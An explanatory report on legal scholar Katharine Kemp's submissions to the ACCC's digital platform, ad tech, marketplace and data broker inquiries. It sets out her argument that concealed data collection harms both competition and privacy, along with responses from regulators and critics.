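# Katharine Kemp's submissions to the ACCC's digital platform and data inquiries

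## What did the ACCC inquiries examine, and what did Kemp submit to them?

Katharine Kemp is an Australian legal scholar at UNSW Sydney who works on competition law, consumer protection and data privacy. She was a lecturer there in early 2019 and has been an associate professor since at least 2023. According to her UNSW staff page, *Associate Professor Katharine Kemp*, she leads the university's Public Interest Law & Tech Initiative and is a member of the Australian Competition Tribunal, which reviews some decisions of the country's competition regulator.

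The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) held three inquiries into digital platforms, such as Google, Facebook and Amazon, between December 2017 and June 2025. Kemp wrote six submissions in response, three alone and three with a colleague. She mainly argues that firms damage competition as well as privacy when they collect people's data in ways people cannot see and give them no real choice about it.

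### The inquiries, 2017 to 2025

The Australian government ordered the first inquiry, the Digital Platforms Inquiry, on 4 December 2017, according to *Digital Platforms* (2019), a submission that Greenleaf, Johnston and colleagues wrote for the Australian Privacy Foundation, an advocacy group. The ACCC was to examine how search engines, social media and content aggregators (services that gather news and other material from elsewhere) were affecting competition in media and advertising. Privacy was not an obvious focus for such an inquiry, and broadcasters and publishers sent in many of the early submissions.

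The ACCC published a preliminary report in December 2018. It made 11 recommendations, according to Holding Redlich's *Insights from the ACCC Chair into the Digital Platforms Inquiry*. More than 100 organisations and individuals responded. Australian Competition Law's web page *Digital Platforms Inquiry* lists Kemp and her UNSW colleague Rob Nicholls among them, along with Facebook, Microsoft, News Corp and the search engine DuckDuckGo.

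Ministers released the final report on 26 July 2019, with 23 recommendations on competition law, consumer protection, media regulation and privacy law. When announcing the report, the ACCC said that the market power of Google and Facebook had distorted competition in advertising, media and other markets, and that consumers knew too little about the data these companies collected and had little control over it. The ACCC also asked for its own permanent digital platforms branch, with standing powers to gather information and a programme of rolling studies. It proposed an inquiry into ad tech as one of the branch's first jobs.

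Ad tech is the chain of software and intermediaries that connects websites selling advertising space with businesses that want to buy it. Some intermediaries auction the space, others act for the buyer or the seller, and others measure what people do after seeing an advertisement. The ACCC began examining ad tech in 2020 through its Digital Advertising Services Inquiry. The final report is dated 28 September 2021, according to Competition Policy International (2022).

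The rolling studies became the Digital Platform Services Inquiry. The government ordered the five-year inquiry on 10 February 2020, according to Consumers' Federation of Australia's *ACCC calls for new competition and consumer laws for digital platforms*. The ACCC reported every six months, ten times in total, usually on a different service. The ACCC (2024) lists reports on private messaging, app marketplaces, the choice of search engines and browsers, online retail marketplaces, regulatory reform, social media and the "expanding ecosystems" of the largest platforms. Later reports covered data brokers (firms that collect information on people and sell it to, or share it with, other firms) and general search.

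Each of these reports is named for the month it was due, not the month it was released. The ACCC released its *March 2022 interim report* (2022), on marketplaces, on 28 April that year, and its *September 2022 interim report* (2022), on regulatory reform, on 11 November. It released the tenth and last report on 23 June 2025.

### The ACCC recommends, others decide

The ACCC can investigate companies under existing law and take them to court. It also runs inquiries, in which it gathers evidence and makes non-binding recommendations. The government decides which to accept, and Parliament must pass any legislation needed.

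After July 2019, Treasury, the economics ministry, opened a 12-week consultation on the final report so that the government could prepare its own response. Treasury accepted written submissions for six of those weeks and published 109 submissions, according to Australian Competition Law's *Inquiry into digital platforms*. The government then responded to the ACCC, and Kemp and Nicholls criticised its response in an article titled *The federal government's response to the ACCC's Digital Platforms Inquiry is a let down*.

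Australia acted quickly on some of the ACCC's recommendations but not others. The ACCC had wanted platforms to adopt codes that would correct their bargaining advantage over news publishers, and by 2021 Australia had legislated a News Media Bargaining Code. In 2019 the ACCC also called for a general ban on unfair commercial practices, to catch conduct that existing consumer law misses. It was still asking for an economy-wide ban on unfair trading practices in its last report six years later. Dean, Zotova and colleagues (2025), in *ACCC calls for increased regulation in Digital Platform Services Inquiry Final Report*, note that four of that report's six recommendations had appeared in earlier ones.

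The fifth report of the later inquiry went through the same process, and Treasury received 70 submissions on it, according to its *Digital Platforms* page. People therefore had at least two opportunities to influence the outcome, first by persuading the ACCC while it was forming its view and then by persuading the government to act on it. Kemp took both opportunities for the first inquiry, writing to the ACCC in March 2019, before it had finished its final report, and to Treasury that September.

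### Three bodies of law

Competition law forbids anticompetitive conduct by a firm with substantial market power, which is roughly the ability to keep prices above the competitive level, or quality below it, without losing too much business. It also forbids mergers that would substantially lessen competition. A firm does not break the law just by being large. Kemp and Nicholls (2019) give the usual reason in *Submission on the Digital Platforms Inquiry*: the firm may have won its position by being more efficient, which benefits its customers, and a better rival may still overtake it.

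The Australian Consumer Law protects buyers more directly. It prohibits misleading conduct, gives consumers guarantees about what they buy, and restricts unfair terms in standard form contracts, which customers can accept or refuse but not negotiate. When Kemp made her first submission, unfair terms were unenforceable, but a firm paid no penalty for using one. These rules are not specifically about privacy, but a company that misrepresents what it does with people's data may be misleading them. The ACCC sued Google on that basis over what the company had told Android users about location tracking.

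The Privacy Act dates from 1988 and applies to federal agencies and many businesses. Its working rules are the Australian Privacy Principles (APPs). APP 3 limits what an organisation may collect to what is reasonably necessary for its functions or activities, and APP 3.6(b) requires it to collect personal information from the person concerned unless that is unreasonable or impracticable. APP 6 restricts the use of information for a purpose other than the original one. The Act generally does not require consent to collect ordinary information. Its effect therefore depends heavily on how words like "necessary" and "related" are interpreted, and by whom.

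All of this applies only to "personal information", which the Act defines as information or an opinion about an identified or reasonably identifiable individual, whether or not it is true or recorded in material form. This includes a customer's name and order history, but not a count of cars on a motorway.

Data from online tracking falls between the two. A firm may know a person only by their device's network address or by a "hashed" email, a string of characters computed from an email address. A given method always produces the same string from the same address, so two companies can match their records on a customer without showing each other the address. It is unclear whether such data is information about a reasonably identifiable individual. Companies often describe it as "de-identified" or "anonymised", which suggests that the Act does not cover it. The European definition of personal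 data is more explicit, naming online identifiers and location data. The ACCC's preliminary report found that platforms' privacy policies used "personal information" in various senses, so readers could not assume the phrase had its legal meaning.

### Why a competition regulator looked at privacy

This is partly because the government's terms of reference were broad. When the preliminary report came out, the law firm Corrs Chambers Westgarth (2018) said the terms had always been likely to take the inquiry beyond competition and consumer law.

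Search and social media platforms are free to use and earn their revenue by selling advertisers access to their users, with personal data used to target the advertisements. An inquiry into the advertising market could hardly leave out that data, its main input. Free TV Australia, which represents the commercial television networks, had told the ACCC in 2018 that the scale of the data held by Google and Facebook was now a significant barrier to entry. The networks had a commercial interest in this complaint because they compete with both companies for advertising. The ACCC nevertheless took the related view that a large platform buying a start-up may acquire data as well as remove a future rival, and that merger law should expressly include data as a relevant factor.

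On the consumer side, the ACCC's inquiry found that privacy policies were long, vague and hard to navigate, and that many platforms offered their terms on a take-it-or-leave-it basis. Rod Sims, then the ACCC's chair, called such policies "almost legal waivers". The ACCC considered the privacy, competition and consumer problems to be intertwined, so it recommended changes to the Privacy Act, even though it does not enforce that Act.

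That job belongs to the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC). The ACCC wanted the existing regulators to share the work rather than take it over itself, with the OAIC writing a privacy code for digital platforms and the Australian Communications and Media Authority handling news and media. This division still leaves gaps. When the ACCC turned to data brokers in 2023, it ruled out examining how Australian privacy law was operating, even though data brokers trade largely in personal information.

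### Kemp's six submissions

| Date | Co-author | Recipient | Subject | Kemp's position at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2019 | Rob Nicholls | ACCC | Preliminary report of the Digital Platforms Inquiry | Lecturer |
| 12 September 2019 | None | Treasury | Final report of the Digital Platforms Inquiry | Co-lead of a UNSW research stream on data and market power |
| 26 April 2020 | None | ACCC | Ad tech | Senior lecturer |
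| August 2021 | None | ACCC | Online marketplaces | Senior lecturer |
| 2022 | Rob Nicholls | ACCC | Discussion paper on new laws for digital platforms | Senior lecturer |
| 8 August 2023 | Graham Greenleaf | ACCC | Data brokers | Associate professor |

Nicholls was a senior lecturer in UNSW's business school, and he and Kemp ran the research stream on data as a source of market power. Their joint submission begins by describing in general terms what they call concealed data practices, then responds to the ACCC's preliminary recommendations one at a time. Kemp (2019) wrote *Submission* alone. It is dated the day Treasury's consultation closed and addresses nine of the 23 final recommendations.

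Kemp's (2020) ad tech submission, *Submission in Response to the Australian Competition & Consumer Commission*, is narrower than the ACCC's issues paper, which covered, among other topics, how much of an advertiser's money the intermediaries keep. Kemp addressed only the use of personal data in the supply chain and some aspects of competition along it. She considered it the ACCC's role to investigate possible breaches of the Australian Consumer Law and to refer possible breaches of the Privacy Act to the OAIC.

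To prepare for the marketplaces inquiry, Kemp spent a week on the 26,000 words of privacy terms that eBay and Amazon publish, and compared them with the terms of two other marketplaces in Australia, Kogan and Catch. She described this work in *How one simple rule change could curb online retailers snooping on you*, published in The Conversation, a news site where academics write for the general public. She has regularly used the site to explain the ACCC's work.

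The 2022 submission is the least known of the six. In February that year, the ACCC published a discussion paper on whether Australia needed new regulatory tools for digital platforms, and sought responses by 1 April, according to its notice *Feedback sought on potential new rules for large digital platforms*. Kemp and Nicholls titled their submission *Balancing the Competition, Consumer Protection and Privacy Regulation of Digital Platforms*.

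Kemp wrote the last submission after the ACCC's digital platforms staff asked for her views on data brokers, according to UNSW Allens Hub's *Submission to Industry re data broker markets*. Her co-author was Greenleaf, a UNSW professor of law and information systems who had by then worked on privacy for more than forty years. *Ignoring privacy practices would distort data broker issues* (Kemp and Greenleaf, 2023) covers only services that use information about individuals, and excludes those that deal only in matters such as weather or traffic.

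UNSW's list of Kemp's publications includes no submission on the ACCC's July 2024 issues paper, which led to the final report. It does include submissions to the Attorney-General's Department, which was reviewing the Privacy Act over much of the same period. Kemp wrote to the department about that review in 2020, 2022 and 2023, and about a draft online privacy bill in 2021.

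## Why does Kemp treat hidden data collection as a competition problem?

Kemp's argument starts from what she calls concealed data practices: firms use people's data broadly while giving them little information or choice about it. In their March 2019 submission to the ACCC, Kemp and Nicholls wrote that a platform engages in these practices when it:

- collects a broad range of personal data, including people's locations and their activity on other companies' websites, and uses it for many purposes, such as building profiles for commercial gain;
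- collects, uses or discloses much more data than it strictly needs to provide the service;
- adopts privacy policies that are too long, broad or confusing for the average person to understand and compare with those of other services;
- begins those policies with comforting statements about privacy and leaves the worrying terms to the fine print;
- uses vague language for what concerns people most, such as disclosure to others, marketing and overseas transfers, without specifying the uses or the third parties;
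- offers no clear, unbundled choices, which would let people refuse the data uses the service does not need and accept the rest.

Read literally, the list describes a platform that does all six things. Kemp's working paper *Concealed Data Practices and Competition Law* (2019) uses a looser definition, which covers any supplier with weak privacy terms that hides the extent of those terms, the resulting practices and their consequences. The paper, published in the *European Competition Journal* in 2020, contains her full argument.

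Her ad tech submission gives a good example of an illusory choice. Sizmek, an Amazon ad-serving business, had a page for refusing cookies from 22 partner firms. Cookies are small text files that a firm places on a person's device to recognise it later. When Kemp clicked "Opt Out All", the page displayed a message that she had opted out. Faint type below showed that the button had disabled cookies from only seven partners. Four others offered no opt-out, and she would have had to approach the remaining 11 herself.

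### Why rivals gain little by offering more privacy

When a service is free, firms compete for users on quality, and Kemp counts the treatment of personal data as part of quality. Firms can only compete on privacy if people can tell a better offer from a worse one. As Kemp puts it, "Consumers will not pay more to avoid a cost which cannot be assessed." If a new search engine collects very little data, its potential users still cannot see what the established search engine does with theirs, so they cannot tell what they would gain by switching. The new search engine may also look worse in other ways, because it earns less from advertising and has less to spend on features.

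Other firms then have little reason to copy the newcomer and good reason to collect more data, which advertisers will pay for. Kemp thinks this may lead to a "race to the bottom" on privacy. She and Nicholls say this can happen even where no firm has substantial market power. In its preliminary report, the ACCC had taken the related but more cautious view that consumers could not make informed choices about their data, and that this might hinder entry by firms with other business models.

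Kemp and Nicholls argue that people's behaviour cannot reveal their privacy preferences when the terms are take-it-or-leave-it and the data practices are hidden. They are replying to the usual objection, the "privacy paradox". Some commentators infer that most people do not care very much about privacy, because they say in surveys that they worry about it but keep using services that collect a great deal of data.

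Decent evidence suggests that people misunderstand the terms. In ACCC research that Kemp cites, 36% of Australian consumers believed that a company with a privacy policy would not share their information with anyone else. Reading the policies is hardly a practical remedy, because the average person would need 244 hours a year to read all of them, according to a 2008 estimate by McDonald and Cranor that she also cites.

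Continued use of a service is weak evidence that people are indifferent to privacy, but that doesn't mean many would switch if they were better informed. Kemp relies mainly on surveys for the claim that they would, and the privacy paradox is a reason to be wary of surveys. How much firms would compete on privacy if they didn't conceal their data collection is still an open question.

### How concealment can protect a dominant platform

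Kemp's second argument is about platforms that already have market power. A platform with more users than its rivals can collect more data. This lets it offer advertisers more detailed profiles and finer targeting, so they pay more for its advertising space. It spends some of the revenue on features that attract more users, who supply more data. Users also attract one another directly, since a social network is more useful to people whose friends are on it.

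Concealment helps keep this cycle going because people do not leave over practices they cannot see. Kemp and Nicholls contrast this with newspapers and broadcast television, which also relied on advertising but whose customers knowingly gave them limited information, such as subscription details.

Competition law tolerates market power that a firm has earned through efficiency, but legal systems differ on what the firm may then do with it. European law can forbid a dominant firm from exploiting its customers. Germany's competition authority relied on this kind of rule in February 2019 when it restricted how Facebook could combine user data from different sources. In the United States, and arguably in Australia, how the platform keeps its position matters because a dominant firm breaks the law only if it also excludes or suppresses rivals. This rule is based on the assumption that poor treatment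 of customers will attract competitors with a better offer, so the market will correct itself.

Kemp argues that concealment stops competition from correcting poor data practices. A platform that hides its practices takes advantage of its users and also weakens rivals that might have offered them better terms. Its market power therefore comes partly from concealment rather than superior efficiency.

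Kemp and Nicholls accept that more features for users and better targeting for advertisers count as benefits, but say regulators must weigh them against the harm to users. In their view, a free service can do more harm than good.

Kemp's argument gives a plausible reason to think that concealment strengthens dominant platforms, but it doesn't show how much of Google's or Facebook's position is due to concealment. Much of the cycle would also work with data that people gave knowingly, and Kemp lists other barriers to entry in digital markets, including network effects and economies of scale. She also doesn't think every data problem comes from market power. In 2023 she took the view that it was not the main problem with data brokers.

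### Harm to people who do not mind

Kemp's argument depends on harms that affect people whatever their attitude to privacy, which she calls "objective detriment". Some antitrust scholars regard privacy as a matter of personal preference. Kemp cites Geoffrey Manne and Ben Sperry, who argue that weaker privacy harms only a small group of privacy-sensitive people who have not used the tools available to protect themselves. If that were the only harm, a competition regulator would have little to weigh against the benefits of a free service.

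The first harm is exposure to breaches and fraud. Someone is more likely to steal or misuse data when firms hold more of it, disclose it more widely and keep it longer. Kemp cites a finding that 11% of Australians had been victims of identity theft by 2016. She counts the added risk as harm even before any theft or misuse occurs, and compares it to medical malpractice that leaves a patient more vulnerable to a disease.

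Profiling also makes people easier to manipulate or exclude. In 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission found data brokers and their clients trading lists with names such as "Financially Challenged" and "Diabetes Interest". Firms can use such information to charge a person more, leave them out of an offer or advertise to them when they are vulnerable. A firm may also be able to combine several sets of data to re-identify someone who gave sensitive information anonymously, then use that information to discriminate against them.

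Kemp compares hidden data collection to a service that requires customers to install software that makes their computers easier to hack. The service is worse for all of them, including those who never find out. She also cites HealthEngine, an Australian app for booking medical appointments. Without patients' knowledge, it sold information about their conditions and symptoms to law firms looking for personal injury clients.

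Kemp thinks regulators should look at how much data collection harms a person, which may have little to do with how much the firm earns from it. This differs from the common idea that people "pay" for free services with their data, under which the remedy might be to pay them a fair price for it.

Kemp's case seems strongest on breaches, since anyone whose data is in a database bears some risk. The effects of profiling are more mixed, because a firm that charges some people more may charge others less. Manne and Sperry also question how a regulator could weigh an improvement in one aspect of a service against a decline in another. Kemp answers that authorities already consider the benefits of free services, which have no market price either, so they should also consider the harms. This is a fair reply to anyone who would count only the benefits, but it does not explain how to compare the two.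 She acknowledges that authorities need better tools for judging quality.

Kemp proposes that authorities consider concealed data practices when applying competition law, though she does not claim that these practices necessarily break it. For instance, if a dominant platform bought a rival known for strong privacy, the loss of competition would be more serious in a market where concealment had already left little rivalry on privacy. The public could also learn from an investigation how firms actually compare on privacy. Kemp and Nicholls used the same reasoning to support closer scrutiny of mergers and stronger consumer and privacy law.

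A group of scholars doubted that the ACCC had found a competition problem. On 12 September 2019, the date of Kemp's submission to Treasury, they sent Treasury a critique of the ACCC's final report. According to the International Center for Law & Economics' *Scholars Challenge Conclusions of ACCC Digital Platforms Inquiry* (2019), they argued that the ACCC's evidence did not support its claim that competition was "not working". They also said the ACCC had almost entirely left out the adverse effects of its proposals, and that the costs of complying with stronger privacy law might exceed the benefits to users.

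If they were right about competition, Kemp's argument about dominant platforms would be much weaker. Her argument about comparing privacy would still hold, because it does not require a dominant firm. The point about costs is relevant to both arguments. Kemp does not estimate what better privacy protection would cost firms, and the center's summary gives no figure either.

### What happens in an advertising auction

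In April 2020 Kemp applied her argument to ad tech. She said firms collect so much data to use it in machine learning, to build detailed profiles that they can use or sell, and to target advertisements and measure the results.

Many websites and apps sell advertising space through real-time bidding, an automated auction that takes place while the page loads. Kemp describes roughly the following steps:

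1. A person opens a page or app. A supply-side platform, which sells space for the publisher, sends out a "bid request".
2. The request may include the page's address, the person's location, details of their device, its network (IP) address and information from data brokers.
3. Demand-side platforms, which buy space for advertisers, receive the request. They try to match the person with records they already hold.
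4. The platforms bid on behalf of advertisers who want to reach that sort of person, and the winner's advertisement appears.
5. Other firms may track what the person does next, to check whether the advertisement worked or how much the advertiser owes.

So a firm can receive data about someone without winning the auction, and may keep it to add to a profile. The UK's data protection regulator found that bid requests could include sensitive categories such as "Mental Health" and "Substance Abuse". Even an app's name can reveal sensitive information, as with Grindr, a dating app for gay, bisexual and trans people.

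Kemp thinks calling such data "de-identified" misses how companies use it. One firm may know a person as 1234 and another may know them as 4321. The firms can use "ID syncing" to establish that both numbers belong to the same person, then combine what they know. They still may not have a name, but they can single the person out, add to the profile and choose what to show them.

Some companies treat data like this as outside the Privacy Act. Kemp quoted The Australian Financial Review's privacy policy, in which the newspaper reserved the right to use "for any purpose" data that did not identify anyone. The courts had not settled whether the Act covers such data. In a case about the telecommunications company Telstra, a tribunal member concluded that an IP address was not "about" the customer, because the network did not allocate it exclusively to one device. On appeal in 2017, the Full Federal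 Court did not rule on that conclusion. Kemp argued that information should count as personal if a firm can use it to distinguish one individual from others, and backed the ACCC's proposal to clarify the definition.

### Does tracking make advertising better?

Contextual advertising targets people by what they are looking at now, so it does not need a profile. In Kemp's example, someone reading a trail-running blog sees advertisements for running shoes and camping holidays. Behavioural advertising requires firms to collect and store much more data, because it targets people by what they did before. Someone who has looked at houses for sale and used a bank's interest rate calculator might see home loan advertisements while checking the weather.

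The economist David Evans, whom Kemp cites, argues that targeting shows people more relevant advertisements, reduces the time they spend searching for products, and brings in revenue that supports free content. He describes consumers as being "paid" in content for receiving advertising.

Kemp objects that people who read the news or use a search engine do not choose the advertising that comes with it, and that the customers of ad tech firms are publishers and advertisers. That may be so, but readers can still benefit from what advertising pays for. Kemp gives a better answer in her working paper, where she argues that firms do not seem to limit their privacy terms to what they need to fund the service, and that many give themselves an open-ended right to use the data.

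She also doubts that behavioural advertising is much better than contextual advertising, even for the businesses involved. Advertisers complain about fraud and the share of their spending that intermediaries keep. She cites evidence that publishers may earn very little extra revenue from behavioural advertising.

That evidence comes from Marotta, Abhishek and Acquisti (2019), in *Online Tracking and Publishers’ Revenues*, a preliminary draft. They examined millions of advertising sales on one media company's 60 websites during one week in May 2016. They compared open-auction sales in which the user's cookie was available with those in which it was not. On average, advertisements sold for $1.18 per thousand with a cookie and $0.74 without one. After adjusting for other differences between the two groups, such as browser, device and location, they estimated that a cookie raised the publisher's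 revenue by about 4%, or $0.00008 per advertisement.

The 4% figure comes from a version of the analysis that used the logarithm of revenue. The adjusted averages were $0.93 per thousand without a cookie and $1.02 with one, a difference of about 9%. Both differences are much smaller than the unadjusted gap. The study measures what publishers received, not how much advertisers or intermediaries gained from tracking.

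Google, which earns most of its revenue from advertising, disputed the result. It cited a study by Johnson and colleagues, in which publishers earned 52% less from users who had opted out of behavioural advertising, and one by Beales and Eisenach, in which publishers earned 37.5% to 66% less from users without cookies.

Later work has not settled the question. Laub, Miller and Skiera (2022), in *The Economic Value of User Tracking for Publishers*, studied 42 million advertisement views from 111 publishers, covering desktop browsing in the EU in 2016, and found that the raw price paid to publishers fell when tracking was unavailable. Kircher, Grossman and colleagues (2026) review the literature in *Privacy Interventions and Publishers’ Revenues*. They report price differences of 21% to 70% in industry experiments but only marginal differences in some academic studies, and call the research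 on the value of cookies inconclusive.

In their own study, which shares an author with the 2019 draft, Kircher and colleagues examined what happened after Apple blocked third-party cookies (those from a firm other than the one running the website) in all iPhone browsers in September 2020. They compared iPhones with Android phones, using about two million advertisement views on American websites from January 2020 to September 2021. They estimate that the block reduced the average website's revenue per iPhone advertisement by 1.2%. Larger websites seem to have lost more, but iPhone advertisement prices were back to about the Android level from June 2021. Prices for desktop advertising, where firms could still track many users, rose for a time.

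This offers some reassurance to publishers who fear privacy measures, although the data covers revenue per advertisement, not total revenue. It is weaker support for Kemp's claim about contextual advertising, because Kircher and colleagues think prices recovered as the industry found other ways to track people. In 2020, when Google announced that its Chrome browser would also stop accepting third-party cookies, Kemp had predicted that firms would turn instead to compulsory logins, data-sharing partnerships and "device fingerprinting", which recognises a device from its combination of technical characteristics.

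## Which recommendations of the 2017–2019 inquiry did Kemp back, and which did she doubt?

Kemp backed most of the ACCC's proposals on privacy and consumer protection, but had doubts, mainly about merger law and privacy certification. In March 2019 she and Nicholls responded to eight of the 11 preliminary recommendations, leaving out two on oversight of advertising and news and one on copyright. The table matches their responses to the final report, using the text of the recommendations from Australian Competition Law and a comparison of the preliminary and final reports by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin.

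| Proposal | Preliminary number | Final number | Kemp and Nicholls' answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add data and potential competitors to the merger factors | 1 | 1 | Doubted that it would change the law |
| Advance notice of acquisitions | 2 | 2 | Doubted under the existing merger test |
| Choice of browser and search engine | 3 | 3 | Backed |
| Platform-neutral media regulation | 6 | 6 | Backed |
| Wider definition of personal information | None | 16(a) | Asked for it |
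| Stronger notices | 8(a) | 16(b) | Backed, if notices name recipients |
| Privacy certification | 8(b) | 17(7) | Had reservations |
| Stronger consent | 8(c) | 16(c) | Backed, with additions |
| Erasure of personal information | 8(d) | 16(d) | Backed |
| Higher Privacy Act penalties | 8(e) | 16(f) | Backed |
| Individual right of action | 8(f) | 16(e) | Backed |
| More funding for the OAIC | 8(g) | None | Backed |
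| Privacy code for platforms | 9 | 18 | Backed |
| Statutory action for serious invasions of privacy | 10 | 19 | Backed |
| Penalties for unfair contract terms | 11 | 20 | Did not oppose |

### Consent and its limits

The ACCC first proposed that consent should be express, opt-in, informed, voluntary, current and specific. Kemp and Nicholls agreed, but wanted consent to be unbundled as well. For example, someone could let a map app use their location to give directions but not to choose advertisements. Without unbundling, a firm could still make people accept unnecessary uses of their data to get the service. Kemp and Nicholls also wanted firms to be required to prove that they had obtained valid consent.

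Kemp and Nicholls drew several of their additions from the Australian Privacy Foundation's submission. One concerned the loose words "necessary" and "related" in the Privacy Act. Greenleaf and colleagues predicted that Facebook and Google would use these words to sidestep stricter consent rules, and Kemp and Nicholls supported their call to tighten both.

The ACCC's final recommendation included much of what they wanted. Firms would need consent to collect, use or disclose personal information unless they needed the information for a contract with that person, the law required it, or there was an overriding public interest. They could not bundle different purposes into one consent, and settings that relied on consent would be off by default. The recommendation did not put the burden of proof on the firm, and a lot would still depend on what a contract makes "necessary".

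The privacy regulator, the OAIC, had reservations about both the wording and the approach. It preferred "affirmative, unambiguous act" to "express", because people can sometimes make their consent clear offline without expressly stating it (OAIC, 2019). Its preferred wording was also closer to European law. The ACCC's final wording, "a clear affirmative act", is close to the OAIC's suggestion.

The OAIC's other concern was that people may understand a privacy risk and accept it anyway because they see no alternative. It developed this point in its *Digital Platforms Inquiry final report submission to the Australian Government* (2019), warning that relying too much on consent shifts the burden of judging complicated data practices to individuals. Asking for consent to routine uses may also tire people, so they pay less attention when it matters.

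The OAIC therefore wanted a general duty to use and disclose information fairly. It also suggested considering "no-go zones" like those in Canadian guidance, which cover practices that consent cannot make acceptable. Examples include profiling that leads to discrimination and demanding employees' social media passwords to screen them.

These doubts also apply to unbundled consent, because people who can refuse still have to understand what they are refusing. Kemp and Nicholls hoped that a privacy code would also limit what platforms could do with data, so they did not rely on consent alone.

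### Notices and the definition of personal information

Kemp and Nicholls wanted notices to identify who was collecting the data, what types they collected and why, and which third parties would receive it. They thought firms should put the most worrying information first and not treat the notice as marketing. A short notice could avoid overloading people by listing the types of recipient and linking to a full list of names. Even if few people opened the list, consumer and privacy advocates could use it to warn others. The ACCC's final report proposed similar layered notices in the platform code, with each recipient's name and contact details in the last layer.

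They also asked for a definition of personal information that clearly included network addresses and other data that can identify someone. The Australian Privacy Foundation and the OAIC sought the same change. The ACCC had not included it in the preliminary recommendations but added it to the final report.

Communications Alliance (2019), the telecommunications industry body, opposed making the change without more study. It argued that a phone's location is not personal information unless someone links it to an identifiable person, and that a wider definition would impose substantial costs that firms would probably pass on to customers. It also thought people might get so many notices from different firms that they would stop reading them.

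It objected more broadly that the ACCC had studied digital platforms but wanted to change privacy law for the whole economy. Communications Alliance said the ACCC should first show that the benefits would exceed the costs. The Australian Industry Group's *Digital Platforms Inquiry Final Report* raised similar concerns about breadth and lack of evidence.

Rules for platforms alone would miss many of the firms that trade in the same data, including most of the ad tech supply chain, though the objection about costs had some merit. The OAIC thought applying the changes across the economy would improve privacy practices.

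Communications Alliance also wanted an exception for a firm's "legitimate interests", like the one in European law, which could cover fraud prevention and security. The ACCC had rejected this as too broad and uncertain. The OAIC was much more sympathetic to the reforms, but it named the European exception as one model the government might consider.

### Is data the price of a free service?

Kemp and Nicholls supported a right to have personal information erased once a person had withdrawn consent and the firm no longer needed the information to provide a service. They warned that firms might keep data by falsely claiming they were still providing a service.

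They expected some people to object that users give their data in return for a free service, so they should not be able to take it back. They replied that it is not clear that users expect the firm to keep and use their data indefinitely. They added that the law already limits the bargains firms can make with consumers, for instance by guaranteeing the quality of goods, and that suppliers have adapted.

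Yun, Ginsburg and colleagues at the Global Antitrust Institute, part of George Mason University's law school, gave some support to the idea of data as a price. In *Australian Competition & Consumer Commission's Digital Platforms Inquiry, Preliminary Report* (2019), they wrote that economic studies almost universally find that people are willing to give up personal information for small payments. If so, many users might accept the exchange even if firms explained it properly.

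That would not justify keeping the data forever, and Kemp and Nicholls' replies seem right on this point. But they do not settle whether a firm may offer less to people who share less data. The OAIC suggested considering "tiered consent", in which people could share more data in exchange for different products or levels of service.

The ACCC's final proposal was broader than the one Kemp and Nicholls had supported. It would have required a firm to erase information on request, even if the firm had not relied on consent to collect it, unless one of a few exceptions applied.

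### Penalties, lawsuits and certification

Kemp and Nicholls wanted penalties under the Privacy Act to at least match those under the Australian Consumer Law. They argued that a privacy breach can do more harm than a consumer law breach, because the risk continues after the data is exposed. Greenleaf and colleagues wanted to go further and follow the European Union, where fines can reach 4% of a company's worldwide turnover.

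Kemp and Nicholls also supported letting individuals sue under the Privacy Act. People would no longer depend on the OAIC to act, and the courts would have more chances to interpret the Act, for instance on the unsettled status of network addresses. They called a separate statutory action for serious invasions of privacy "long overdue".

Kemp and Nicholls seriously doubted only one privacy proposal, certification. The preliminary version would have required some businesses to pass external audits and display a privacy seal. Kemp and Nicholls noted that such schemes had a poor record overseas. Greenleaf and colleagues gave a likely reason, which is that a certifier loses a paying customer when it refuses a seal. The ACCC's plan avoided part of this problem by making certification compulsory and testing firms against the Privacy Act. The OAIC supported the idea but wanted another body to approve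 the auditors. The final report only listed certification as a question for a wider review of privacy law.

### Why voiding an unfair privacy term does little

Kemp and Nicholls were more hesitant about penalties for unfair contract terms because they worried about the compliance burden on the many firms, large and small, that use standard form contracts. But the existing remedy worked badly for privacy, so they did not oppose the change.

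Making an unfair term void helps customers when the term requires them to do something. For example, if a gym contract unfairly charges members A$500 for leaving, a member can refuse to pay.

A privacy term usually permits the firm to do something rather than requiring anything of the user, so the user has nothing to refuse. If an app's terms unfairly allowed it to sell users' location histories, a user would probably have to go to court for a declaration that the term is unfair and an order to stop the firm relying on it. Even if the user won, the buyers would already have the data.

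Penalties could discourage a firm from writing an unfair privacy term. This is a good argument for them, although someone would still have to persuade a court that a particular term was unfair.

### Mergers and search engines

Kemp and Nicholls thought the law probably already covered the ACCC's two proposed merger factors: the data a buyer would acquire and the loss of a potential competitor. They suggested that the ACCC explain the importance of data in its merger guidelines, which would make its decisions more predictable.

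They agreed that dominant platforms have reason to buy rivals before anyone else sees their potential, but thought it inappropriate to require advance notice while the law only prohibited mergers that would substantially lessen competition. They said notice would be more reasonable if the merging firms had to prove that the deal was harmless, or if the test became a "material" lessening of competition. They did not explain the connection, but presumably early notice is of limited use if the regulator still cannot prove that buying a small start-up would do enough harm.

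Greenleaf and colleagues went further and wanted compulsory notice backed by severe penalties. Communications Alliance feared that notice could make it harder for start-ups to raise money, since founders and early investors often hope to sell to a larger company.

Yun and colleagues doubted that the acquisitions had harmed competition. Instagram had about 30 million users when Facebook bought it in 2012 and more than a billion by 2018. That growth is hard to interpret because nobody knows how Instagram would have done as an independent competitor. Yun and colleagues acknowledged that it might have competed with Facebook, but thought this too speculative to justify a special rule.

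Kemp and Nicholls supported making people choose a browser and search engine instead of giving them a default. Google had about 90% of general search, so rivals could hardly match what it could bid to be the default. They expected most people to choose Google anyway, but thought the choice could give rivals a chance to compete.

Yun and colleagues replied that defaults save people time and are common in competitive markets. They also pointed out that in 2009 Microsoft's Internet Explorer, which defaulted to Microsoft's own search engine, had about 55% of the browser market. By 2018 Chrome and Safari had 82% between them, yet Google's share of search stayed above 90% throughout. This is decent evidence that defaults do not explain most of Google's success, but weaker evidence on whether they hold back a new search engine that people have never tried.

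The ACCC narrowed its final recommendation to Google, which would have to give Australian Android users the choices it was introducing in Europe.

### The government's response

Kemp's September 2019 submission to Treasury covered final recommendations 1, 2, 3, 6, 16 and 18 to 21. These replaced the eight recommendations she had addressed with Nicholls and added a proposal to ban certain unfair trading practices. She also discussed the competition issues that concealed data practices raise.

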